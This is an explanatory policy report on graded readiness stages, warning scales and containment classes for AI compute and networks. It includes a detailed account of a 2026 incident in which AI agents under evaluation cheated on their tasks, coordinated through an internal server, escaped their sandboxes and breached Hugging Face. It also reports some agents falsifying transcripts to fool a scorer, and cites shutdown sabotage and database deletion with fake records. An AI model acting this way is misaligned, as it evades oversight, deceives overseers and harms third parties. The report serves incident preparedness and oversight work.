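# Readiness stages for controlling AI compute and networks before a formal emergency

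## What readiness stages are and why they would come before emergency powers

A readiness stage is a declared level of preparation that sets out who must do what before a government turns to emergency powers. While the evidence that an AI system is dangerous is still incomplete, officials and companies would prepare in steps to slow, isolate or shut it down. Armed forces have used graded alerts for decades, and energy ministries use them for gas shortages. Most proposals for AI readiness stages date from 2025 and 2026.

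Suppose an official learns that an AI system is copying itself onto rented servers and that its developer cannot stop it. The official may have only hours to find out which data centres hold the copies, who at each one can cut the power or the network link, and which law permits the order to do so. Most of this information could be compiled beforehand, without declaring an emergency.

### The basic terms

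Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. Networks are the cables, equipment and internet services that connect data centres to each other and to their users. Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, hospitals and payments. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

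Third-party data centres host nearly all current AI systems, so controlling AI depends mainly on controlling compute. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that disconnecting users from a data centre, or closing it, stops the AI inside. A model on a privately owned machine is harder to shut down because the command needs remote access, which the owner may have disabled. The concentration of AI in data centres also makes a shutdown disruptive. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions inside data centres can put vital national functions at risk, now that US government and defence bodies are building AI into their work.

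*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition of loss of control from that year's International AI Safety Report, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The incidents of 2026 did not meet that definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model under test that could not load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a live State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. In a more serious breach in July, mentioned in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, OpenAI's models reached a production database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. US agencies call events of this size "control incidents", meaning that an AI agent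 takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. Readiness stages would mostly have to rely on evidence from these smaller incidents.

Formal emergency powers are legal powers that a government gains only by declaring an emergency or making a similar legal finding. For example, the US president must declare a national emergency before using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) lists the act among the most promising laws for overseeing frontier AI, along with the Defense Production Act and the export control rules. The export rules need no declared emergency, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic cut off its two newest models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible. According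 to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), his larger complaint was that no coherent framework settles when the government should use such power or by what standard. A government can thus hold a strong power over AI without any agreed steps leading up to its use.

### Warning levels, readiness stages and response classes

Writers on AI emergencies often run together what officials know, what people must prepare and what responders do.

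A warning level grades how strong the evidence of danger is. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes the clearest example for AI, a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 1, researchers have seen troubling behaviour only in laboratories or controlled tests. At Level 5, the means of control have broken down. A move up the scale does not require any company or ministry to do anything.

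A response class is a group of measures matched to the severity of an incident. Gruetzemacher defines three, ranging from Class 0, which includes closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems, to Class 2, which extends to shutting down power supplies. According to the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), US officials already rate the severity of cyber incidents from Level 0 (white) to Level 5 (black), where Level 5 means an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or human lives. The scale covers all kinds of digital incidents and has no special provision for AI compute.

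A readiness stage sits between a warning level and a response class. Declaring one would oblige named people to prepare, for example by staffing a control room or testing that a data centre can disconnect a customer within an hour. If a warning level led straight to a response class, a few ambiguous laboratory results could be enough to close a data centre, and analysts who knew this would hesitate to report them. But if a warning level required no action, officials could watch the evidence build for months and still not have the phone numbers they needed when the emergency began.

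The US military's DEFCON scale, which runs from 5 in peacetime down to 1, is a readiness scale in this sense. An early proposal on an online forum, the "AI Development Readiness Condition", applied the same countdown to AI, from level 5 for the first stages of progress to level 1 for imminent threats. Despite its name, it was closer to a warning level, because its author did not settle who would declare a level or what anyone would then have to do.

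### The five parts of a complete stage

A stage that officials could use has five parts. The right-hand column gives an invented example to show how specific each part would need to be.

| Part | What it settles | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The evidence or event that starts the stage | Two developers report within a month that AI agents left their test environments |
| Deciding authority | Who declares the stage and answers for it | A named minister, on written advice from a technical institute |
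| Permitted measures | What officials may demand, and from whom | Round-the-clock contacts at large data centres and a shutdown test within seven days |
| Time limit and review | When the stage lapses and who examines it | Thirty days, with a report to a parliamentary committee before any renewal |
| Step-down | The finding that lowers or ends the stage | An independent evaluator confirms that the repaired containment works |

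The trigger is the hardest part to write. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the US government to decide in advance which "red-lines" or "triggers" would activate its response plans. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) still found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. They also point out that models may behave differently when tested, so a trigger based only on test results could fail to activate. Reported incidents are stronger evidence, but developers have a reason to delay reporting if they expect it to lead to demands on their data centres.

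Authority matters because an AI incident would involve several departments, which is why Wasil and colleagues asked for a clear division of responsibilities among US agencies. A time limit protects the people who have duties under a stage. Officials would declare a stage on incomplete evidence, and without an expiry date a temporary alert could become lasting regulation that no legislature had passed.

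Moving down a stage needs positive evidence that the threat is gone, and a week without incidents is not strong evidence of that. Gruetzemacher argues that responders who relax containment before removing the threat end up back where they started, since a hostile system might have left dormant copies on other devices. The best-developed rule so far applies inside companies. Under joint guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026, operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart an agent, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

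### Preparation and restriction

Much of this work needs no exceptional power. Any government can keep a list of contacts at data centres and developers, run exercises with willing companies and back up its own essential systems. Operators can inventory their compute and test their shutdown procedures. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI), from NIST, NSA and CISA, advises developers to run drills, open a channel for reports from outsiders and build mechanisms that can quickly block or terminate an agent. All ten of its practices are voluntary.

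Inventories are dull but important, because an AI agent can have access to many tools and connected services at once, and isolating one machine may not stop it. Participants raised this problem at a workshop held by the US standards agency NIST in May 2026, and the workshop report stresses detailed records of models, agents, infrastructure and outside dependencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon's cloud business, told NIST that the teams that respond well "did the governance work when it was boring," and that organisations should work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking their own operations.

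Other measures restrict someone's rights or property, such as cutting off a company's customers, severing a network link, ordering a data centre to power down or seizing equipment. Each of these needs a legal basis and some way to challenge it.

Compulsory preparation falls in the middle. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment proposed by the British MP Alex Sobel in May 2026, which would have made data centre operators install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Such duties cost money and need a statute, but Parliament could pass one before a crisis, without declaring an emergency. The main argument for putting readiness before emergency powers is that legislators have time to debate the burdens, while the most serious measures remain subject to a stricter legal test.

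Preparation also appeals to people who disagree about slowing AI down. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the signatories wanted these tools ready for future use and did not call for a change of pace now.

There are real objections to readiness stages. A contact list does not compel anyone, so an operator who doubts the danger may refuse to disconnect a paying customer until a court or minister orders it. Shutdown equipment creates a new target, because an intruder who gained control of it could cause the outage the plan is meant to limit. One country's preparations also cover only the compute within its jurisdiction. These are reasons to design the stages carefully and combine them with legal powers, but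 they do little to support entering an emergency with no preparations.

### A timing example

The case for preparing early comes down to a comparison of times. Let *T*<sub>detect</sub> be the time from the start of an incident until a responsible person knows of it, *T*<sub>decide</sub> the time until someone with authority gives an order, and *T*<sub>act</sub> the time until operators have carried it out. Containment, meaning measures that stop an incident from spreading, succeeds only if

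*T*<sub>detect</sub> + *T*<sub>decide</sub> + *T*<sub>act</sub> < *T*<sub>spread</sub>

where *T*<sub>spread</sub> is the time the incident takes to outgrow what responders can isolate.

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. An AI system starts at one site, and the number of sites it occupies doubles every four hours. Responders can isolate at most 64 sites at the same time. The system reaches 64 sites after six doublings, so *T*<sub>spread</sub> is 24 hours.

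| | Cold start | Prepared start |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| Decide | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| Act | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 40 hours | 8 hours |
| Sites occupied by then | 1,024 | 4 |

The cold start misses the deadline by 16 hours, while the prepared one finishes 16 hours early. Most of the time saved is in making the decision, because officials no longer have to look for the right people and the right law. Under these assumptions, extra capacity does little to make up for lost time, since doubling it from 64 sites to 128 saves only four more hours.

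A cooperative company could plausibly act within two hours. When the Commerce Department sent its order in June 2026, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. But Anthropic ran the service itself and chose to obey. An order to dozens of data centres in several countries would take longer to carry out.

Detection is the weaker step in practice. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, lists some of the year's delays, including 72 days before anyone detected a false tip that an Anthropic model had sent to the Philadelphia police, and 84 days between a breach in Australia and OpenAI's notice to the Australian authorities. The second figure measures the time to notification, which may differ from the time to detection, and neither case involved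 a system spreading from site to site. But if an incident can spread in a day and takes weeks to detect, even fast later steps will come too late. Monitoring and prompt reporting therefore belong in the lowest stage.

Even a prepared team can be too slow. If the system in the example doubled every 30 minutes, responders would have three hours, and the prepared team's eight-hour response would come too late. Gruetzemacher accepts that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that at the highest levels of severity the time between detection and intervention may be too short for containment. Such cases call for a circuit breaker, an automatic halt designed to be reset quickly. Someone must install, test and authorise it beforehand, so even the fastest incidents require a readiness stage. Human decision-makers help most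 in incidents that unfold over hours or days.

### What governments have adopted

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have adopted a full scheme that links AI warning stages to control of compute and networks. The research proposals each cover only part of such a scheme. The Institute for Security and Technology's scale grades evidence. Gruetzemacher sets out measures but leaves aside detection and verification. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the evaluation company Apollo Research, distinguishes degrees of loss of control and offers policymakers tools for preparing.

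In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA advise each operator to set its own severity scores for incidents. They leave work on "Incident Severity Scores" for the future, so there is no common federal scale. The White House has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and Hoefer reports that in mid-October its AI task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found open questions about implementation and legal authority in the administration's AI Action Plan, and the question of legal authority is still unsettled.

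Britain has gone no further. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the government rejected a last-resort shutdown power, arguing that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere. In October, ministers announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says a major one could play out "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

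## Warning levels for loss of control: the Institute for Security and Technology's scale

Declaring a readiness stage requires first judging how strong the evidence of danger is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed a method for this called indications and warning from military intelligence. American analysts developed it after the Second World War to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and buildups of equipment. They worked out what an enemy would probably do before attacking, then watched for it.

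An indicator is a behaviour that would suggest danger if it occurred, and an indication is evidence that it has occurred. For example, an enemy moving fuel to its launch sites is an indicator, and a photograph of the fuel trucks is an indication. In the AI version, indicators are behaviours that could signal progress towards loss of control, and indications are documented cases of those behaviours in laboratories or in systems in use.

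The seven indicators came from four closed meetings of AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts in 2025, along with interviews and two crisis exercises.

| Indicator | What the AI system does | A case the authors cite |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues goals its operators did not intend while appearing to comply | Models behaved better when they recognised a test |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight, or coordinates with other AI systems to get round controls | Models learned to target the 2% of users who were susceptible and behaved normally with the rest |
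| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs in people | A coding assistant deleted a live database, then created over 4,000 fake user records |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond its limits | None of the cases carries this label |
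| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that worked in training but causes failure or harm elsewhere | A game-playing agent ran past a coin because coins had always been at the end of the level |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its safety properties in use | Models tuned for safety changed over repeated deployments |

According to the paper, all seven behaviours have already appeared across experiments, academic research and products. The evidence is uneven, with most of the eleven cases coming from experiments and a gap under unauthorised resource acquisition. This is surprising because that is the behaviour a data centre or network operator would be best placed to notice. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 has since filled the gap.

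### The six levels

In the scale, "production" means ordinary use outside tests.

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 0, white (baseline) | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, green (low) | Indications only in research environments or controlled evaluations |
| 2, yellow (medium) | Several research findings converge on one indicator, or isolated production incidents occur; behaviour in deployed systems remains sporadic |
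| 3, orange (high) | Multiple production incidents show consistent patterns; two or more indicators occur together in one system; and/or earlier anomalies become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, red (severe) | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
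| 5, black (emergency) | Control mechanisms, including containment, are fundamentally compromised, corrections fail and harm occurs at scale; and/or a system has pursued misaligned objectives with cascading effects across connected systems or critical infrastructure |

In their summary, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues refer to "five warning levels" but list six. The number is correct if Level 0 is a baseline and only the other five are warnings.

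A note to the table describes a threshold of reversibility, above which operators cannot restore systems to a safe state "without destructive measures". Below it, timely intervention can still prevent escalation. The note gives no level number for this threshold, but Verma placed it between Level 3 and Level 4 in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). Verma said that people can still intervene and correct course at Level 3, but that this ability "may start to break down" at Level 4, which is more cautious than the note's wording.

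Reversible intervention is therefore supposed to end around the start of Level 4. But the table's Level 4 criteria do not include irreversibility, so a case can meet them and still be reversible. The July incident was nearly such a case.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, requires an AI agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and left off many of the safeguards its customers' models have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible for the incident that followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

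The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found one in Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Agents that were meant to work alone used it as a message board, and then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. On 10 July one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed online and shared them with the others.

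According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They also obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The three reviewers came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, and OpenAI did not pay them for the work.

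OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

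Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were involved. OpenAI realised this on 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and one day after a new internal alert. OpenAI went public on 21 July and later called the incident a "warning shot".

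### Where the breach falls on the scale

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published five months before the breach and took no formal position on the current level of risk. The classification below is this report's own.

| Criterion | Relevant facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2: isolated production incident | The agents were under test, but they broke into live systems | Probably |
| Level 3: two or more indicators together | Agents took credentials and access, and coordinated with each other to get round security controls | Yes |
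| Level 4: three or more indicators | Goal misgeneralisation could be the third, since training had rewarded similar cheating | Disputed |
| Level 4: strategic concealment | Agents tried to falsify records of their own actions | Disputed |
| Level 4: measurable harm | Agents took private data and credentials | Yes |
| Level 4: widespread production incidents | One major breach, with a few accounts affected at other services | No |
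| Level 4: undermining safety mechanisms | Agents bypassed the controls on outbound network traffic | Yes |
| Level 5: corrective measures ineffective | Hugging Face contained the intrusion and OpenAI shut the model down | No |

Careful readers could disagree first about whether this was a production incident. Level 1, which covers controlled evaluations, seems wrong because the harm fell on a working company's servers, and an evaluation whose subjects have reached the open internet is no longer controlled. A reader who looks only at the AI system might still choose Level 1, because the main model was never in production. OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model" in its first statement, and a week later corrected this to a research prototype that it had never intended to release.

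Concealment is harder to judge. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small. In every case they saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool an automated scorer, and none of the reasoning they read was about misleading humans. The scale defines deception as creating false beliefs in people, so on a strict reading this tampering would not count. On a broader reading it could, because the scorer was part of the oversight and an agent able to fake its record for a scorer could also fake it for an investigator. OpenAI observed no tampering that changed the logs its graders and monitors see.

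The wording of Level 4 causes a third disagreement. Its first line lists four kinds of evidence separated by semicolons, and it is unclear whether a case needs all four or only one. If it needs all four, the breach does not qualify, because production incidents were not widespread. But the second line, about systems that undermine safety mechanisms, follows an "and/or", so it seems to be enough by itself.

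Level 3 is the easiest rating to defend. A literal reading of the table gives Level 4, but Verma's reversibility test supports Level 3 because both companies regained control. Even that result is open to argument, because OpenAI had to wipe compromised machines and start rebuilding a cluster, a database and storage systems, which a literal reader could call destructive measures. Analysts can tolerate a one-level disagreement, but officials could not if Level 4 gave them the power to disconnect a data centre.

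### Using the scale as a trigger

The scale prescribes no measures at any level. The method allows for them, since in intelligence work an indication can set off a response that planners have already written. The authors promise later publications on reducing the risk. For now, a government that adopted the scale would have to supply all the measures for compute and networks itself and decide who sets the level.

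The scale also has no rules for lowering the warning level. Level 0 requires that nobody has observed any indication, even in research, and researchers have already published many. If this requirement is taken literally, the world can never return to Level 0. A time window would solve this, for instance by counting only evidence from the past twelve months.

The scale is also somewhat unclear about what its levels measure. A section headed "Where might we be today?" treats it as a reading of worldwide risk, like a national terrorism threat level, but the phrase "three or more indicators in a single case" describes one incident. A worldwide reading might justify more exercises and better contact lists everywhere, but officials could not use it to work out which data centre to call.

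The scale's most serious weakness is timing. The paper acknowledges that by Level 4 a system may already be deployed at scale, so switching it off would also interrupt the customers and services that rely on it. Preparations for a shutdown would have to begin at Level 2 or 3, while the evidence is still mixed. In July, the level would have gone up only after the event it was meant to warn of, because analysts outside the two companies had no public evidence until 16 July, three days after the main intrusion ended. OpenAI had held relevant evidence since May.

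### Triggers that do not wait for harm

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, examine when an already detected incident should go beyond national handling to international coordination. This question is narrower than the one a readiness scheme has to answer, but much of their work on triggers also applies to such a scheme.

From 27 candidate criteria they kept eight, which an assessor works through in order:

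1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope, or does an exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Does it meet one of a few conditions for immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a pattern of related incidents?
5. What kind of harm has it caused, and how severe is it?
6. Is it spreading across borders in a way that needs coordination to contain?
7. Could it leave irreversible harm with effects beyond the country concerned?
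8. If it was a near miss, did it expose a weakness that matters to other developers or countries?

The result is escalation, an alert or no action. An alert provides information or support without mobilising anyone internationally, so officials can respond to an incident that is worrying but unclear.

The third criterion matters most for readiness stages, because it lets officials act before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues give three examples:

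- an AI system provides expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone steals the weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) of a model that could significantly help people to misuse it;
- an AI system evades the control of its frontier developer.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado justify the shortcut by arguing that there is little time to intervene and that no single organisation can see the whole path from the first failure to the final harm. For example, a developer may know that thieves have copied its model but never learn what they did with it. The full paper reserves these triggers for cases where severe and possibly irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts.

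In principle, the third example would have helped in the Hugging Face case. By 9 July, two days before they ran code at Hugging Face, agents had broken out of their sandboxes and bypassed OpenAI's network controls. A rule based on evasion would have required escalation then, before there was a victim. But OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing. It might also have argued that it was still in control because it could end the test at any time. "Evades control" needs a definition that an on-call engineer can apply, such as "reaches any outside network that its operator has not approved".

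Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten documented incidents, varying the details to see when the result would change. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One of the alerts concerned a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. One of the incidents that led to no action was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, where nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The ricin case shows a drawback of putting causation first, since the cause is often unknown early in an incident. A readiness scheme would do better to assign such cases to "alert" than to drop them.

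### Rules that miss incidents

The same paper compares its criteria with the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. It identifies three designs that are likely to miss or misclassify incidents when developers are responsible for escalating them.

Some rules require confirmed harm. The developer sees the danger first but usually cannot see its effects on others, so by the time anyone confirms the harm, it may have spread too far to reverse. Gomez and colleagues would add immediate triggers like those described above.

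Other rules apply to each incident separately, so they miss harm that builds up from many small events. The proposed remedy is to group incidents that occur within a set period and share a root cause, such as the same model, similar behaviour or a common adversary. OpenAI's experience suggests that companies need this rule internally as well. Staff saw one part of the problem in late May, another on 27 June and a third on 5 July, and none of the three looked like an emergency by itself. The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

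The last design copies its thresholds from legal language. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes an infringement of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", and a duty officer can hardly determine within an hour whether one has occurred. Gomez and colleagues recommend choosing measurable substitutes beforehand and rehearsing them on real cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's scale has a similar fault because it gives no numbers for "widespread", "sporadic" or "measurable harm".

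A later version of the paper adds a fourth faulty design, in which a rule requires a distinct event even though the harm is a continuing condition. Its example is psychological harm to chatbot users, which has no clear starting date. Loss of control could also be a continuing condition if it developed gradually, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect. A trigger would then need a baseline, such as the normal rate at which agents break their limits, and a threshold above it. Nobody has a reliable baseline because so few incidents have been recorded.

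### What incident reports have to supply

A trigger works only if someone knows that its condition has occurred. Gomez and colleagues therefore treat triggers as the last of three layers, which depends on the other two, shared definitions and data. If two developers define an escape differently, or only one of them records escapes, nobody can tell whether escapes are becoming more common.

Before harm occurs, AI developers hold nearly all the useful data and have the least institutional incentive to report it. Gomez and colleagues take this as an argument for mandatory reporting. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires its signatories to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, and SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". But the researchers found no binding AI framework that requires reports of near misses, although there are precedents for using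 such reports in aviation and industrial safety.

The events of early July show what such a duty could add. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. OpenAI's technical report describes no warning about the agents themselves to a government or other companies at that point, and Hugging Face had no reason to expect an attack five days later.

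A useful near-miss report could be short. For a readiness stage, officials would want to know when the first sign appeared, what the system reached, where it is running, whether its operator can stop it and which outside services it touched. They would also need technical details that another victim could recognise. On 20 July the two companies connected their investigations because OpenAI's responders had found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face's evidence included the name of OpenAI's server. An agency that received both companies' evidence in a common format might have made the connection sooner.

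Early reports will contain gaps and mistakes. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of 24 July, neither company had yet disclosed the exact date of the attack. A trigger that requires settled facts will be delayed for weeks, so the first measures should cause little disruption and be easy to undo.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind for its own staff. When its monitoring system sends one of its most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had by default let the test continue while they investigated. A government could similarly require developers to report any containment alert they cannot explain within a fixed time, even if nobody has yet been harmed.

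## Graded containment of data centres, networks and power

Even after a prompt incident report, officials must still decide what to switch off and who may order it. In July 2024 Wasil and colleagues proposed steps for the first 48 hours after the US government detects AI research accelerating out of control. They said the government should halt the system's development, secure its weights and convene AI and national security experts. They left later steps to the president and senior advisers, and did not grade any of the steps by severity. They also pointed out that a junior official who received a credible warning might not know whom to tell, and that a senior official might not see why AI that speeds up AI research threatens national security.

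Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 is the most developed attempt so far to grade the response. It sorts measures by how much they disrupt the infrastructure that AI systems need: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. The order runs roughly from least to most collateral damage.

### The three classes

| Class | Reach | Against an adversarial system | After an accident |
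|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, deploying other AI systems as a countermeasure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Compute clusters, cloud regions and networks | Splitting or closing networks, denying compute, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, national network segmentation, emergency limits on compute |
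| 2 | Critical infrastructure over a wide area | Shutting down power and production, with catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting cross-border links |

Higher classes of containment require higher authority. In Class 0, the developer or site operator can usually end the incident without outside help. Class 1 measures also affect bystanders, such as other customers of a cloud region, so someone with legal power over those bystanders has to give the order. For deliberate measures against an adversarial system, Gruetzemacher wants a national-security-level authorisation framework in which each further step needs a more senior decision-maker. Class 2 requires the highest political authority and extremely confident verification of the threat.

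He does not say which offices these are. A legislature would have to decide, for instance, whether a minister could close one cloud region or only the head of government could. A footnote adds that planners may need a protocol for shutting down infrastructure by default if nobody can reach the people who control it. Such a protocol would delegate the most serious decision in advance, and an ordinary communications failure might then trigger a shutdown.

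The gap between Class 0 and Class 1 is large. Gruetzemacher expects an incident too big for one data centre to involve many copies or many cooperating agents, so responders would rarely need to restrict only two or three sites. The Hugging Face breach was smaller than the incidents he has in mind, but it spread beyond one company and ended without any regional restriction. A readiness scheme has to cover incidents of that size too, so it would need a level between one site and a whole region.

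### Circuit breakers and escalation

Circuit breakers suit accidents caused by fast, tightly connected systems. For example, trading agents at several firms might begin reacting to each other faster than anyone can follow. The agents are not trying to defeat the responders, and cutting the connections between them stops the spiral. Operators can then investigate and reconnect. Gruetzemacher models circuit breakers on the rules that halt US share trading during steep falls, the equipment that disconnects parts of a power grid when its frequency leaves the normal range, and the rapid shutdown systems in nuclear reactors.

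AI circuit breakers could work at several scales. A facility might limit how quickly an AI system can make decisions by itself, a country might prepare to split its networks, and several governments might agree beforehand on how to separate theirs. Breakers at every scale should fail safe, so that a damaged one leaves the system disconnected. Gruetzemacher thinks designers could start now with fairly little political difficulty. OpenAI's central halt system, introduced in 2026, is a related device.

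An adversarial system is one that intentionally undermines human control. Because it could resume doing so once reconnected, responders keep each restriction in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher borrows the escalation ladder from the nuclear strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling, whose ladders were partly a means of signalling resolve to an opponent. His version is mainly meant to keep the response proportionate and ensure that a suitably senior person approves each step.

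In the first hour, responders may not know whether they face an accident or an adversarial system. Gruetzemacher concedes that the distinction matters for detection and that he has not explained how to draw it. A sensible default would be a breaker that trips automatically but stays off until a person resets it, based on evidence about the cause. If the incident turned out to be an accident, the delay would mean some hours of lost service, but mistaking an adversarial system for an accident could do far more harm.

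After a breaker trips, Gruetzemacher proposes that systems restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and stay there until operators verify that the fault is gone. If the system is adversarial, operators might instead restore infrastructure in parts, for example by turning on power while networks stay disconnected. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment is the surest method, but he doubts that anyone would pay for that after anything less than a near-existential disaster.

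Circuit breakers would miss some accidents. Under what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", a society comes to depend on AI over many years while people lose the skills to manage without it. No single day looks abnormal enough to trigger a halt, and by the end a halt would do great damage. For Class 2, his table includes automatic international shutdowns, but he warns in the text that a false positive would be too harmful for circuit breakers to be a good choice. He would consider them only with extreme thresholds, for cases where people could no longer carry out containment themselves.

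### Matching the class to the incident

Officials also need a way to decide which incidents deserve which class. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works on the subject and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. They placed these on two scales, severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Three degrees of loss of control emerged:

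- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, up to human extinction.

Deviation corresponds roughly to Class 0, and the bounded degree to Classes 1 and 2. The strict degree has no corresponding response class, because nobody would be left to respond. Stix and colleagues argue that each degree calls for different legal duties and operational responses, and that confusing them leads people to overreact to minor failures and prepare poorly for serious ones. They also worry that vague definitions will lead to "crying wolf" and make people sceptical of the whole subject.

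The taxonomy is limited as a tool for duty officers because its plot uses economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, which makes the two scales less independent than they look. Economic damage also becomes clear late, so a response class would do better to rely on the early facts in a near-miss report.

How quickly a problem is detected also limits the choice of class. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices, and that firewalls and malware detection, although essential, may not be enough. They want developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and rehearse written escalation rules. They ask governments to consider mandatory reporting, share information about compute and improve coordination between industries and countries. Companies' safety frameworks still differ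 on how to escalate a risk, so the same event could lead to an emergency call at one developer and an internal ticket at another.

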